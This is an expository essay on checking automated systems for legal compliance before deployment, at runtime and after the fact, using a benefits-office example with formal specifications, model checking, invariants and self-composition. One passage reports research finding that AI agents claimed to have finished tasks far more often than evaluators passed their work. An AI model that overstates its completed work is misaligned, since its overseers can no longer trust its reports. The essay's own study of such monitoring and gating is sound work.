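# Checking automated systems for compliance before deployment, at runtime and after the fact

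## Three moments at which compliance can be checked

Compliance checking means finding out whether a system follows the rules that apply to it, which may come from a statute, a contract or an organisation's own policies. The system may be a conventional program, a model that has learned its behaviour from data, or an AI agent, which is a language model that plans its own steps and carries them out with software tools. Before deployment, engineers can consider all the runs a system could have and check whether any would break a rule. At runtime, a second program can follow the current run and flag a breach as it happens. Afterwards, an auditor can read the records to check past runs and their effects.

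Consider a public benefits office that has handed its decisions to software. People apply online, and the software collects evidence, verifies identity, approves or refuses, and pays. Four rules bind the office:

- Rule A: the office pays nobody before it has verified that person's identity.
- Rule B: the office eventually decides every application.
- Rule C: the approval rates of two groups of applicants differ by at most 5 percentage points.
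- Rule D: two applicants who differ only in ethnicity get the same decision.

Rules A and B have close counterparts in practice. Connecticut has caseworkers verify the identity of everyone who applies for food benefits. Its *Verifications* instructions require applicants to supply the necessary proofs before approval, except in expedited cases, where proof of identity is still mandatory. Connecticut also wants a decision within 30 days of filing. Rules C and D are simplified versions of two ideas of equal treatment.

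### Traces and specifications

A trace is the recorded sequence of a system's states or actions in one run. If handling one application in the office counts as one run, its trace might be: application received, identity verified, application approved, payment sent, each with a date. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, distinguish the run, which may go on forever, from the finite beginning observed so far. Rule B depends on this distinction, even though an application closes in three weeks.

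A specification is a rule restated precisely enough that a machine or an auditor can decide whether the system followed it. For rule A, the specification could be that in every trace, "identity verified" comes before any "payment sent". Even for this short rule, someone must decide whether a verification from two years ago counts and whether an emergency voucher is a payment. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) describe a program's specification as a set of invariants, which are facts about its behaviour that hold whatever its internal state or input. They add that laws are imprecise, often on purpose, so people can still dispute whether the property an engineer established is the one the law requires.

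### What each check examines

An a-priori check takes place before deployment and is meant to cover every run the system could have. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2014) defines a process as the set of its possible traces. The process fully complies with a body of rules if every trace does, and partially complies if at least one does. Suppose the office's software receives an application and then either refuses it, or verifies identity and afterwards sends a payment and a letter in either order. All three possible traces comply with rule A. If a designer then runs verification and payment in parallel to save time, some of the new traces put the payment before verification and break rule A, so the process only partially complies.

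An a-priori check often examines a description of the system. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes the static check as comparing a model of the design with the regulatory requirements. People can then carry out the process in ways the model does not contain, and *Reviewing Uses of Regulatory Compliance Monitoring* (2025) gives this as the reason for checking executions as well. Testing before release is weaker than the machine-checkable proof Kroll and colleagues describe, because testing covers only some runs, while the proof establishes in advance how the program behaves in all cases.

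A runtime check examines the current run while the system operates. A program called a monitor reads a trace of the run and reports whether a rule is met, broken or still undecided. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's model chooses its tools, their arguments and its own wording as it goes, so the same deployment can comply in one dialogue and not in another, even if the code, prompt and model weights are unchanged. The paper concludes that an agent's compliance with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is a runtime problem. That seems right for a single dialogue, but it leaves open whether someone could prove beforehand that a surrounding program stops certain actions in every dialogue.

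A post-hoc check works on records of past runs or on their outcomes. An audit does this systematically, examining records, decisions or outcomes against a stated standard. Auditors traditionally checked samples by hand. *Why Do Banks Find Business Process Compliance So Challenging?* (2022) describes a shift towards continuous auditing and towards software that examines every transaction. Some outcomes may not appear in the system's own records, such as whether an appeal tribunal reversed a refusal or whether the applicant lost a home while waiting.

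Let T be the set of traces the system can produce and P the set of traces a rule permits. An a-priori check tests whether T ⊆ P. A runtime check tests whether a single trace t, still growing, has stayed within what P permits. A post-hoc check tests whether R ⊆ P, where R is the set of recorded traces. An auditor can learn about the system from a post-hoc check only if the records are faithful.

All three checks can use the same technique. Governatori's compliance checker, Regorous, steps through a trace, works out which obligations are in force after each task, and marks them as fulfilled, violated or pending. Before deployment, Regorous does this for simulated traces of the whole process. The same procedure can run after each live event, or replay a log for an auditor. A nightly job that checks the office's open applications is therefore a runtime check, but would be a post-hoc check if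 run on closed files.

### Four kinds of rule

Rule A is a safety property, meaning a rule that something bad, though not necessarily dangerous, never happens. Any breach therefore shows at a definite point in the trace. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set P of infinite executions. P is a safety property if every execution outside P has a step i such that no continuation of its first i states lies in P. Nothing that happens after that step can undo the breach. For example, if the office pays a stranger and verifies the stranger's identity the next morning, it has still breached rule A.

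Rule B is a liveness property, a rule that something required eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define a property P as a liveness property if every finite execution α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P. An application may have sat untouched for 400 days, but the office could still decide it tomorrow, so no finite trace can show that rule B is broken. Many ordinary rules combine safety and liveness. For example, "The office keeps a file open until it decides, and it does decide" forbids closing the file before a decision and requires that a decision be made. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

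A deadline changes what kind of property rule B is. If the office must decide within 30 days, it violates the rule at a definite time, when day 31 arrives without a decision. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response "eventually" is a classical liveness property, while a response within a fixed time behaves much like safety because time moves forward. The trace must therefore contain a clock that advances. A duty can also outlast a missed deadline. Governatori calls an obligation perdurant if it stays in force after it is violated. He gives the example of an Australian telecommunications code under which a supplier that misses the two-day limit for acknowledging an emailed complaint still has to acknowledge it. Similarly, an office that has not decided by day 31 has broken the 30-day rule but can still satisfy the original rule B.

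The two kinds of rule so far concern one trace at a time, but rule C is a statistical property, a rule about rates or averages over many decisions. If the office approved 620 of 1,000 applicants in one group and 550 of 1,000 in the other, the gap is 7 points and rule C is broken, but no single one of the 830 refusals is the breach. Auditors often meet such rules. López and Hildebrandt (2024), in *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance*, contrast a policy for each trace (a charge to the credit card always precedes delivery) with an aggregate one (20% of all cases go to an outside adviser for extra auditing). A specification of rule C must also state the period and the population, and whether the rule applies to the decisions actually made or to the rates the system would show in the long run. These can differ widely in small groups, since with 20 applicants in each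 group a single decision moves a rate by 5 points. Conventional monitors check rules about the order of events, and according to *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025), monitors that work as finite automata cannot check statistical fairness rules.

Rule D is a relational property, which compares two or more runs. If the office refuses an applicant, whether the refusal is acceptable depends on the trace for an applicant who differs only in ethnicity, and such a person may never have applied. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of such rules. A trace property P is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if T ∈ H, so satisfaction depends on the whole set of traces. One of the paper's examples, similar in form to rule D, requires that removing the commands of users with high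 security clearance not change what users with low clearance observe. Another resembles rule C. "The mean response time in each execution is under a second" is a trace property, but the same bound on the mean over all executions is not. The type of rule therefore depends partly on what counts as one run. If the office's whole year were a single trace, the year's approval rates could be computed from that trace alone, and a rule about them would be a trace property.

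Complying with one of rules C and D does not guarantee complying with the other. Software that never reads ethnicity may satisfy rule D but break rule C by refusing one group far more often, because the groups differ in income or in the paperwork they can produce. An office could also even out its approval rates by treating similar applicants differently according to ethnicity, which would satisfy rule C but break rule D.

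### Where the division comes from

The three-way split comes from research on business processes, the ordered tasks through which an organisation does its work. *A Framework for the Systematic Comparison and Evaluation of Compliance Monitoring Approaches* (Ly, Maggi and colleagues, 2013) divides the support that organisations need into compliance checks at design time, monitoring during runtime and post-mortem analysis. The paper presents this division as the lifecycle of compliance without arguing for it, then compares runtime monitoring tools by ten functions drawn from the literature and five case studies. Its examples are mostly about order and time. For example, someone must sign a payment list above €10,000 before it goes to the bank, and a passenger ship that leaves Amsterdam must moor in Newcastle within 16 hours.

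Research concentrated on the design stage. López and Hildebrandt reviewed 46 compliance frameworks published up to 2017. All of them dealt with the design of the process, while 10 also dealt with analysis after the fact and 4 with execution. The review included only frameworks built on formal models, which probably made design more prominent in the count.

Legal writing identified two moments for checking compliance, before a decision and after it. Kroll and colleagues distinguish ex ante approaches, which aim to establish that a decision process works as expected, from ex post approaches, such as review and oversight once someone has decided. They observe that technologists mostly study ex ante approaches, while existing institutions mostly practise ex post ones. They propose using ex ante approaches to secure evidence for ex post ones. Their scheme has no separate category for checking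 a decision in progress.

For AI agents, runtime checking has been divided further. In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) sort methods that act on a deployed agent into post-hoc verification, runtime enforcement and completion gating. Completion gating tests the agent's claim to have finished before anyone accepts the result, but usually leaves the earlier steps unconstrained. They found that, across seven models and 87 tasks, the rate at which agents claimed completion exceeded the rate at which the official evaluator passed their work by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points.

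### Watching or blocking, process or outcome

A monitor in the strict sense only detects violations. Leucker and Schallhart state that runtime verification itself typically does not affect the program's execution, even after finding a violation, although other methods build on it to intervene. A gate is a runtime check that allows or refuses an action before the system carries it out. For rule A, a monitor reports that a payment was sent before verification, while a gate holds the payment back. One component can do both. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, an interceptor around the agent's tool calls evaluates the rules on the live trace, blocks events that break them and writes a log for auditors. Not every legal duty suits a gate. Van Binsbergen and colleagues point out that some obligations require users to take actions that cannot be technically enforced, or that designers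 choose not to enforce to preserve users' freedom of choice. They want systems in which violations can occur and people can see them and respond with penalties or compensation.

Checking how the office reached a decision also differs from checking whether the decision was right. Kroll and colleagues use the term procedural regularity for decisions made under announced rules, applied consistently in each case, and they stress that an office can have it and still follow bad policy. An office can also follow its procedure perfectly and wrongly refuse someone because a wage record is wrong. Conversely, a decision can be right even when the reason given for it is wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) tests whether the explanation for a benefits decision supports that decision in law, but an applicant may be ineligible even if the explanation fails the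 test. If the office refuses someone because her income exceeds a limit that applies only to smaller households, for example, her savings might still disqualify her. The office's rule A concerns the process, so checking it requires a record of the order of events. Anyone with the list of decisions and the applicants' groups can compute the gap in rule C without knowing how the office decided.

### What to ask of each check

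Checks differ in the access they need. Reasoning about every possible run requires the program or a faithful model of it. A monitor needs the live events, and a gate must also be placed between the decision and the payment. An auditor needs records that the office may never have kept. For rule C, those records include each applicant's group, which some offices avoid collecting.

Checks also differ in which rules they can decide and in whether they produce a proof, an estimate or a finding about one case. The four kinds of rule matter here because a method that can decide rule A may not help with rule D.

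Every check also has a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the check does not itself establish. For example, if a document scanner accepts a forged passport, a proof that "identity verified" always comes before "payment sent" is still valid, but the system pays the forger.

The last question is whether the check acts before harm, which depends on both the check and the harm. The office can try to recover a payment it should not have made, but if it wrongly refuses a family, correcting the decision eight months later does not undo the time the family went without the money.

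## Turning a legal rule into a test a machine can apply

All three checks compare a system's behaviour with a specification, so the specification is part of each check's trusted base, and it can be wrong. Let L be the set of traces that the law permits, and let P now be the set that the specification permits. The benefits office wants to know whether T ⊆ L. A proof before deployment establishes only that T ⊆ P, a monitor compares the live trace with P, and an auditor who replays the log tests whether R ⊆ P. All three checks can pass the same unlawful payment if P contains a trace that is not in L, and can report a breach that never happened if P omits a trace that is in L.

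### Formalising rule A

The simple specification of rule A, that "identity verified" comes before any "payment sent", has a gap. Suppose that Ana and Ben apply as a couple, and the office verifies Ana's identity but pays Ben. The trace satisfies the specification, because neither event carries a name. The events need a variable for the person:

> For every person x and time t, if the office pays x at time t, then it verified x at some time s < t.

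A proof can succeed even when a link of this kind is missing. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) had an AI write formal interfaces for transfers in an online bank. The AI named a paying user and a paying account but omitted the condition that the user owns the account. The proof that transfers never change the total amount of money still succeeded, because the total doesn't depend on who owns the accounts. Farchi found the omission by reading the specification.

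Someone also has to decide who x is. If the office sends rent straight to a landlord, the wording of rule A seems to require a check on the landlord, though its author was probably thinking of the tenant. If x is the tenant, a thief who changes the bank details on a verified tenant's claim can collect the money without any breach of the rule.

"Verified" needs a definition too. The software might log the event whenever a check finishes, including when the applicant fails it. A passed check might expire, or the office might withdraw the result after learning that the passport was stolen. "Pays" could cover emergency vouchers, payments that a bank returned and the office sends again, and arrears for the estate of someone who has died. Even "before" is open to interpretation. If the log records only dates, s < t forbids paying on the day of the check, while s ≤ t lets the office pay in the morning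 and verify in the afternoon. One possible result is:

> For every applicant x and time t, if the office sends a regular benefit payment on x's claim at time t, then x passed an identity check at some time s with t − 2 years ≤ s < t, and nobody withdrew the result between s and t.

The two-year limit, the restriction to regular payments and the choice of the applicant as x are additions to the wording of rule A. An engineer at another office could choose one year and include vouchers. Both offices could then prove that their software complies with "rule A" and still treat the same applicant differently.

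### Exceptions, permissions and cross-references

Suppose another sentence in the office's rules allows it to issue an emergency voucher before verification. The office cannot break this sentence, because it is a permission, but the sentence changes what rule A requires. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, at the University of Pennsylvania, developed a logic for such sentences, using the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for blood banks. Three of their examples, in shortened form, are:

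1. Except as sentence 2 specifies, the blood bank must test every donation for hepatitis B.
2. The blood bank need not test donations of source plasma, which is a blood component.
3. To test for hepatitis B, the blood bank must use a screening test kit.

In the logic, each sentence has a label, a mark as an obligation or a permission, a precondition and a consequence. An organisation conforms if it meets every obligation. A permission matters only when an obligation refers to it. The precondition of sentence 1 is that x is a donation and that sentence 2 does not exempt x. To evaluate this precondition, the checker first applies sentence 2, attaching a note, in effect "no test needed", to each donation of source plasma. It then applies sentence 1 to the donations without that note. The bank may still test source plasma, and it may use any kit to do so, because sentence 3 covers only the tests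 that sentence 1 requires.

An engineer could instead merge sentences 1 and 2 by hand into "test every donation except source plasma". Dinesh and colleagues advise against this in general. The full version of sentence 1 has six exceptions, which other sentences qualify further, and a merged rule can be exponentially larger than the original sentences.

If the references are kept, a sentence that requires something exactly when it does not require it never gets a truth value, and working out whether a large collection of notes implies an exemption can take a very long time. In the blood-bank rules, however, a single note was enough to settle each reference, so the researchers could replace the reference with the precondition of the sentence it pointed to. Their prototype covered 12 sentences and checked 10,000 synthetic donations in about 17 minutes.

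The blood-bank formula also shows how easily a translation can lose part of a rule's meaning. It requires only that the bank *eventually* test the donation, so a bank could comply by testing blood after a patient had received it, unless another sentence forbids that.

Some exceptions turn on what nobody has been able to show. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, translated a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. If nobody knows who the parents are, a direct translation therefore goes wrong:

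- The program cannot prove that the child has a qualifying parent.
- It concludes that the child has none.
- It treats "the contrary" as shown and withholds citizenship.

The Act intends the opposite. Sergot and colleagues avoided the error by treating the contrary as shown only when both parents are known and neither qualifies.

The benefits office faces a similar choice whenever a record is missing. For rule A, it can safely treat a missing identity check as a failed one, because either should stop the payment. But if it treats a missing payslip as proof of zero earnings, it may pay the wrong amount.

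### Rules and standards

The Nationality Act also contains undefined standards, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse". Whoever applies a standard has to weigh the facts of the case, whereas a precise rule, such as a two-year limit, specifies in advance which facts count. The simplest approach, which Sergot and colleagues took, is to assume that the standard is met and give a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen if he is of good character". They also discuss using rules of thumb from earlier cases, but these would not cover every new case.

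Suppose rule A required only "reasonable steps" to verify identity. A letter from a shelter might be enough for a homeless applicant who has lost every document, but not for someone who has simply left a passport at home. The office could instead require two documents from an approved list. A machine can check that, but P would then exclude the homeless applicant, even though the law would let the office pay them. "Proportionate" is at least as hard to turn into a test, because the decision-maker has to weigh the harm a measure does to one person against its purpose. Stopping a month's benefit over a missed appointment might be proportionate for one person but not for another who was in hospital that day.

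The office can also keep the standard and have software check something narrower, such as whether an authorised officer judged the steps reasonable and recorded why before the payment went out. This is a safety property, and software can check it before deployment, at runtime and after the fact. Someone reviewing the file still has to judge whether the officer's reasons were good.

The line between rules and standards is not sharp. "Newborn infant" looks precise, but it is unclear whether the term covers a three-week-old child. Until a court or another authority decides such a case, L has no settled boundary there, and a specification that draws one goes further than the law does.

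### Writing law as code

Sergot and colleagues argued that translating a statute into logic is useful even if nobody runs the program, because it exposes unintended ambiguity and lets drafters derive a rule's consequences before it comes into force. While translating the British Nationality Act, for example, they noticed that it has no provision for an abandoned child whose parents turn up later and do not qualify. Running the program can also show which rules led to each answer. The Act was a favourable choice, though, because it was relatively self-contained and had no case law to take into account when they first coded it in 1983.

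They also had to work by trial and error. Their first version of section 1 concluded only that someone was a citizen. They had to add the date and the legal ground to handle a later subsection. To handle another section, they had to replace "x is a parent of y" with "x is a parent of y on date z", because a child could become legitimate when its parents married. They compared their rules to mathematical axioms, which can be used to prove theorems but can't be justified with equal rigor themselves.

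Catala is a more recent programming language made for statutes. *Catala* (2021) describes its default logic with priorities, in which a general rule holds unless a higher-priority exception applies. Legislation often has this structure, so the code can follow the text closely enough for lawyers to read the two together. The designers expressed complex sections of the US tax code and the French family benefits computation in Catala, and proved its compilation scheme correct. The proof covers the step from Catala to executable code, but people still have to translate the statute into Catala and could misread it.

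Coding a law can also commit the program to one contestable reading without anyone noticing. *Rules, Computation and Politics* investigated this for French housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022, *Règles, calcul et politique*). The researchers had no access to the official source code, so they replicated the program and met the ministry officials who write the housing law. They identified three types of small, unnoticed choices made in translating the law into code.

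Supporters of law as code can reply that an office has to choose a reading of the rule whenever it automates a decision, and that publishing readable code at least lets outsiders find and contest that choice. This is convincing when the alternative is a secret program, but less so when it is a caseworker, who can abandon a reading that gives an absurd result and whose mistakes affect only her own cases. A mistake in code affects everyone the code applies to, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts from averaged income.

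Another reply is that the statute can take precedence over the code wherever they conflict. That keeps the question open in law, but it helps only people who realise they can object. Where an office knows that a reading is disputed, it could code both readings, run each application through both, and send the cases where the results differ to a person.

### Specifications written by language models

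Language models now do some of this translation, and the most detailed test of how well they write specifications comes from software engineering. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) starts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues in existing software projects, each with human-written tests and a known correct fix. For every issue, AI agents produced a formal specification and a proof that a correct implementation satisfies it.

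The researchers accepted a specification only after it passed several checks. The verifier had to accept the correct implementation and reject the original, faulty one. It also had to reject most versions of the correct code in which the researchers had changed a single operator. Language models then tried to refute the specification with counterexamples. One issue concerned a plot that cuts off part of its data. Its specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's bounding box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, an oversized box would have counted as correct.

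Ma and colleagues tested one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of issues for which the model's patch (its proposed code change) passed the hidden tests. The ranges cover three verification languages.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
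| A correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

A correct specification raised the rate from 85% to about 95%, while agents that wrote their own specifications gained nothing. The tests also missed many faults. An auditing model looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the known fix, and found them for 134 of the 500 issues (26.8%). The paper describes this as about a quarter of the patches that passed, but only 425 passed, so the share is closer to a third.

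In a separate experiment, agents wrote specifications from the issue and the existing code, without seeing the fix. On average, 56% of the specifications passed an audit by a panel of language models. The most common failing was that a specification covered only some of the behaviour the issue concerned, which Ma and colleagues call a lack of faithfulness. An engineer would make the same mistake by specifying rule A for the main payment program and forgetting a second program that sends out arrears.

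The gain to about 95% depended on specifications whose writers had seen the correct fix and the hidden tests. A benefits office applying a new statute has no equivalent. The closest substitute would be a set of cases that courts have already decided, but these would give little guidance on the statute's disputed parts.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing a much lower figure: only 24.8% to 34.2% of language-model translations were semantically correct on one benchmark. The numbers come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models turn descriptions of simple tasks into PDDL, a language that describes a starting state and a goal for planning software. A planner could solve 94.4% of GPT-4o's outputs, but only 24.8% described the right problem. A smaller model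 with extra training on the task got 34.2% right.

That evidence is narrow. The benchmark has three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms and paint tiles, and many errors came from models adding object types that the given domain did not use. Newer models have also done better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave about 60 of the benchmark's problems to newer models and let them revise their answers after automatic feedback. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% when it also saw a worked example, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. In Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, six models each translated more than 92% of video game testers' informal goals correctly.

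None of these tasks involved interpreting a law. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) comes closer, with scenarios based on UK immigration requirements, an invented statute and an invented insurance policy. Leading models answered all 43 scenarios correctly in a set with straightforward eligibility logic, but failed on exceptions nested inside other exceptions. The paper proposes having language models write the rules and a logic engine apply them. The engine's results matched the benchmark's own formal rules in all 225 scenarios. This is good evidence that the engine applies rules consistently, but it does not test whether a language model would have written the right ones.

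### Which errors each check can reveal

Checks before deployment can expose a specification that is too strict or contradicts itself. When a proof fails, the verifier may produce a trace that breaks the specification, and a lawyer may say that the law allows the behaviour it shows. To find a specification that is too weak, engineers can test it on behaviour known to be wrong, as Ma and colleagues did with the faulty code. They can also compare its results with trusted answers. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) does this for Dutch planning law by comparing the outcomes of models that AI generated from the legal text with those of hand-made models that citizens and businesses already use. But if nobody thinks of the case that the specification gets wrong, the proof succeeds without revealing the error, and defects have survived proofs even in security software.

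Running the system exposes cases that nobody thought of. If a gate stops a lawful payment, the applicant will probably complain, and the office may discover that its definition of "verified" leaves out a valid document. If the gate lets an unlawful payment through, the error is harder to notice because the monitor raises no alarm. The absence of alarms can also mean that the relevant case has never come up. Farchi therefore distinguishes rules that the system has never violated from rules that the run has covered, and requires the run to include, among other things, both successful and failed transfers of each type. For rule A, the office could check whether its monitor has ever processed a payment made after someone withdrew a verification. If it has not, months without an alarm provide no evidence about that part of the specification.

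An auditor who replays the log against the same specification will repeat its errors. Outcomes can reveal those errors, because other people judge them by other standards. Suppose the office counts an identity as verified once an applicant uploads a passport scan that the software can read, and can prove that every payment follows such an upload. A year later, 300 people report that strangers have claimed benefits in their names. Their reports show that the specification permits payments that rule A was meant to prevent. A proof that T ⊆ P could not have revealed this, because it takes P as given.

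A tribunal can supply the same kind of evidence when it overturns a refusal that the specification permitted. Someone has to read the decision, because the tribunal may have relied on new facts without disagreeing with the office's reading of the law. Tribunals hear only from people who appeal. To find errors that affect everyone else, the office could give a lawyer a random sample of closed cases to decide again, without showing her what the program decided.

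## Proving conventional programs compliant before deployment

Once the office has settled on a specification, an a-priori check has to establish that T ⊆ P. The set of traces T is usually infinite because people can apply in any number and any order. Model checking and deductive proof can cover all of these traces because they reason about the states a program can be in.

### A payment program with a fault

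For each applicant x, a small payment program stores two facts. V(x) means that x has a valid identity check on file, and Q(x) means that a payment to x is waiting in a queue. Both start out false. The program has four operations:

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| verify(x) | If x passes the identity check, set V(x) to true |
| approve(x) | If V(x) is true, set Q(x) to true |
| withdraw(x) | Set V(x) to false |
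| pay(x) | If Q(x) is true, send the payment and set Q(x) to false |

The specification is rule A without the two-year limit, so the office pays x only if x passed an identity check earlier and nobody has withdrawn the result since. The program looks compliant because it never approves anyone without a valid check.

### Model checking

A model checker starts from the initial state, applies every possible operation, and repeats this for each new state it reaches. For one applicant, the search goes as follows:

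1. At the start, V and Q are both false, and only verify can change anything. It makes V true.
2. From there, approve makes Q true as well.
3. With both true, withdraw makes V false but leaves Q true.
4. In that state, pay sends money to someone whose identity check the office has withdrawn.

The model checker reports the trace that breaks the rule: verify, approve, withdraw, pay. A tester who never thought of withdrawing a check between approval and payment would have missed it. The engineer repairs the program by making withdraw(x) also set Q(x) to false. A second search reaches only three states, none of which allows a breach. The result covers traces of any length, because even an endless trace only moves among these three states.

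Model checkers can also check liveness properties such as rule B. If a program has finitely many states, a run that never decides an application must eventually repeat a state, so the checker looks for loops without a decision. It finds one here, because the office could keep verifying an applicant and withdrawing the result forever. To prove rule B, the engineer must assume that staff do not do this.

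Checking every state is difficult because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of applicants. Two yes-or-no facts about one applicant have four combinations, but ten applicants have about a million and 100 have about 10^60. Storing one 32-bit number, such as an amount of money, can multiply the total by four billion. This is called state explosion, and a monitor avoids it by following only the run that actually happens. Engineers can often shrink the model. In the payment program, each operation affects only one applicant, so checking one applicant is enough. It would not be enough if applicants drew on a shared budget.

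### Proof by invariant

Deductive proof can cover any number of applicants at once. It uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every operation. The payment program needs two:

> I: For every x, if Q(x) is true, then V(x) is true.
>
> J: For every x, if V(x) is true, then x has passed an identity check and nobody has withdrawn the result since.

At the start V and Q are false for everyone, so I and J both hold. The rest of the proof assumes that they hold before an operation and shows that they hold after it:

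- verify(x) sets V(x) to true only after a passed check, which preserves J. Making V(x) true cannot break I.
- approve(x) sets Q(x) to true only if V(x) is true, which preserves I. It does not change V(x), so J still holds.
- withdraw(x), as repaired, sets both to false, so neither statement requires anything of x.
- pay(x) sets Q(x) to false, which cannot break I, and leaves V(x) alone.

By induction, the invariants I and J hold in every reachable state. When pay(x) sends money, Q(x) is true, so by I, V(x) is true, and by J, x has a passed check that nobody withdrew. This proves rule A. With the original version of withdraw, the proof fails at the third step.

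A proof can fail even when the program is correct. If the engineer had left out the invariant I, the proof would have failed at pay(x), because nothing would have excluded a state in which Q(x) is true and V(x) is false. The repaired program never reaches that state, but the engineer has to prove that too. Finding invariants strong enough to exclude such states is often the hardest part of the work.

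Restoring the two-year limit exposes another fault. A check can expire overnight while the payment is in the queue, without anyone running an operation. The passage of time therefore has to count as an operation, and pay(x) has to verify the check's date before sending money.

In practice, software splits the argument into small logical claims, called proof obligations, like the four steps above. Automatic solvers can prove many of them. For the harder ones, a person or an AI writes the steps in a proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), whose small core program, the kernel, checks each step.

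A proof about a program's specification applies to the code only if the code matches the specification. Farchi's bank-transfer proof covers only the specification, and nobody proved that the AI-generated Python code matches it. That would take a refinement proof, which shows that the specification allows everything the code can do.

### Proving rule D with two copies

Rule D compares two runs, so an invariant about a single run cannot express it. The usual solution is self-composition: engineers combine two copies of the program into one larger program and prove a safety property of that. Suppose the office decides applications like this:

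1. Set the limit to 1,200 for a single person and 1,900 for a larger household.
2. Store the applicant's ethnicity for the yearly statistics.
3. Approve if income is at most the limit, and otherwise refuse.

The second copy has its own variables, such as income′, household′ and ethnicity′. The engineer assumes that every input except ethnicity is the same in both copies, and must prove that decision = decision′ at the end. Since household = household′, both copies set the same limit. Since income = income′, both comparisons give the same result. The proof doesn't use ethnicity = ethnicity′, so rule D holds for every pair of applicants. If someone later adds a fraud score that depends on ethnicity and can change the decision, the proof fails, and a model checker could produce two applicants whom the program treats differently.

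The program reads ethnicity, which the office needs to check rule C. Self-composition allows this as long as ethnicity does not affect the decision.

Using two copies also takes more work, because a program with N states can have up to N² pairs of states. Running the copies in step often makes the proof easier. For example, if the program adds up twelve payslips, the engineer only has to show that the two totals are equal after each payslip, without describing what the total is.

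The result depends on what counts as an input and what counts as a decision. If the program uses postcodes that closely track ethnicity, the proof still succeeds, because it compares only people with the same postcode. It also succeeds if an outside agency supplies a biased credit score and the engineer treats that score as one of the inputs that are equal. If the program makes one group wait six weeks longer for the same answer, the proof still succeeds unless "decision" includes the date.

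### What Rice's theorem rules out

By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. In the case of rule A, for any program M that makes no payments, we can write a new program that runs M and then, if M finishes, pays an unverified stranger. The new program breaks rule A exactly when M finishes. A procedure that could decide rule A for every program could therefore decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

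This does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program, such as the payment program, follows rule A. It also does not rule out a procedure that sometimes returns "don't know", or one that works for every program in a restricted language. The office needs only one payment program that it can prove correct, and it can rewrite or reject any program that it cannot prove correct.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a model checker could in principle search them all, but state explosion usually makes this infeasible.

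### The cost of proof by hand

For decades the main obstacle to proving programs compliant was labour. The best-known program to be proved compliant is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the part of a system that has full control of the hardware. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what a more abstract specification allows, and that every call to the kernel finishes.

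The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and about 9 into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Proving more than 150 invariants took 80% of the effort in the first of the proof's two stages. The team found 144 defects in the code during verification, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and a port to another processor. The kernel now runs in security- and safety-critical systems, according to Heiser (2026).

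### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a program is really about a mathematical model of it. Besides the specification, its trusted base can include:

- the model of the environment, such as the network, the disk and other organisations' services
- libraries and connecting code that nobody has verified
- the compiler, which turns source code into machine code
- the hardware
- the proof tools themselves.

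The payment program's proof assumes that the identity service's answer it receives for each person is correct for that person. Suppose a slow reply about Ana arrives while the office is dealing with Ben, and the networking code attaches it to him. The program then marks Ben as verified and pays him. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the environment is false.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found mistakes of this kind in real software. They spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers, and found 16:

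| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

One server treated the result of a single network read as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. In another case, a client could hide an extra command inside a request and make later reads return wrong values. Two of the bugs in the tools could make a verifier accept incorrect programs.

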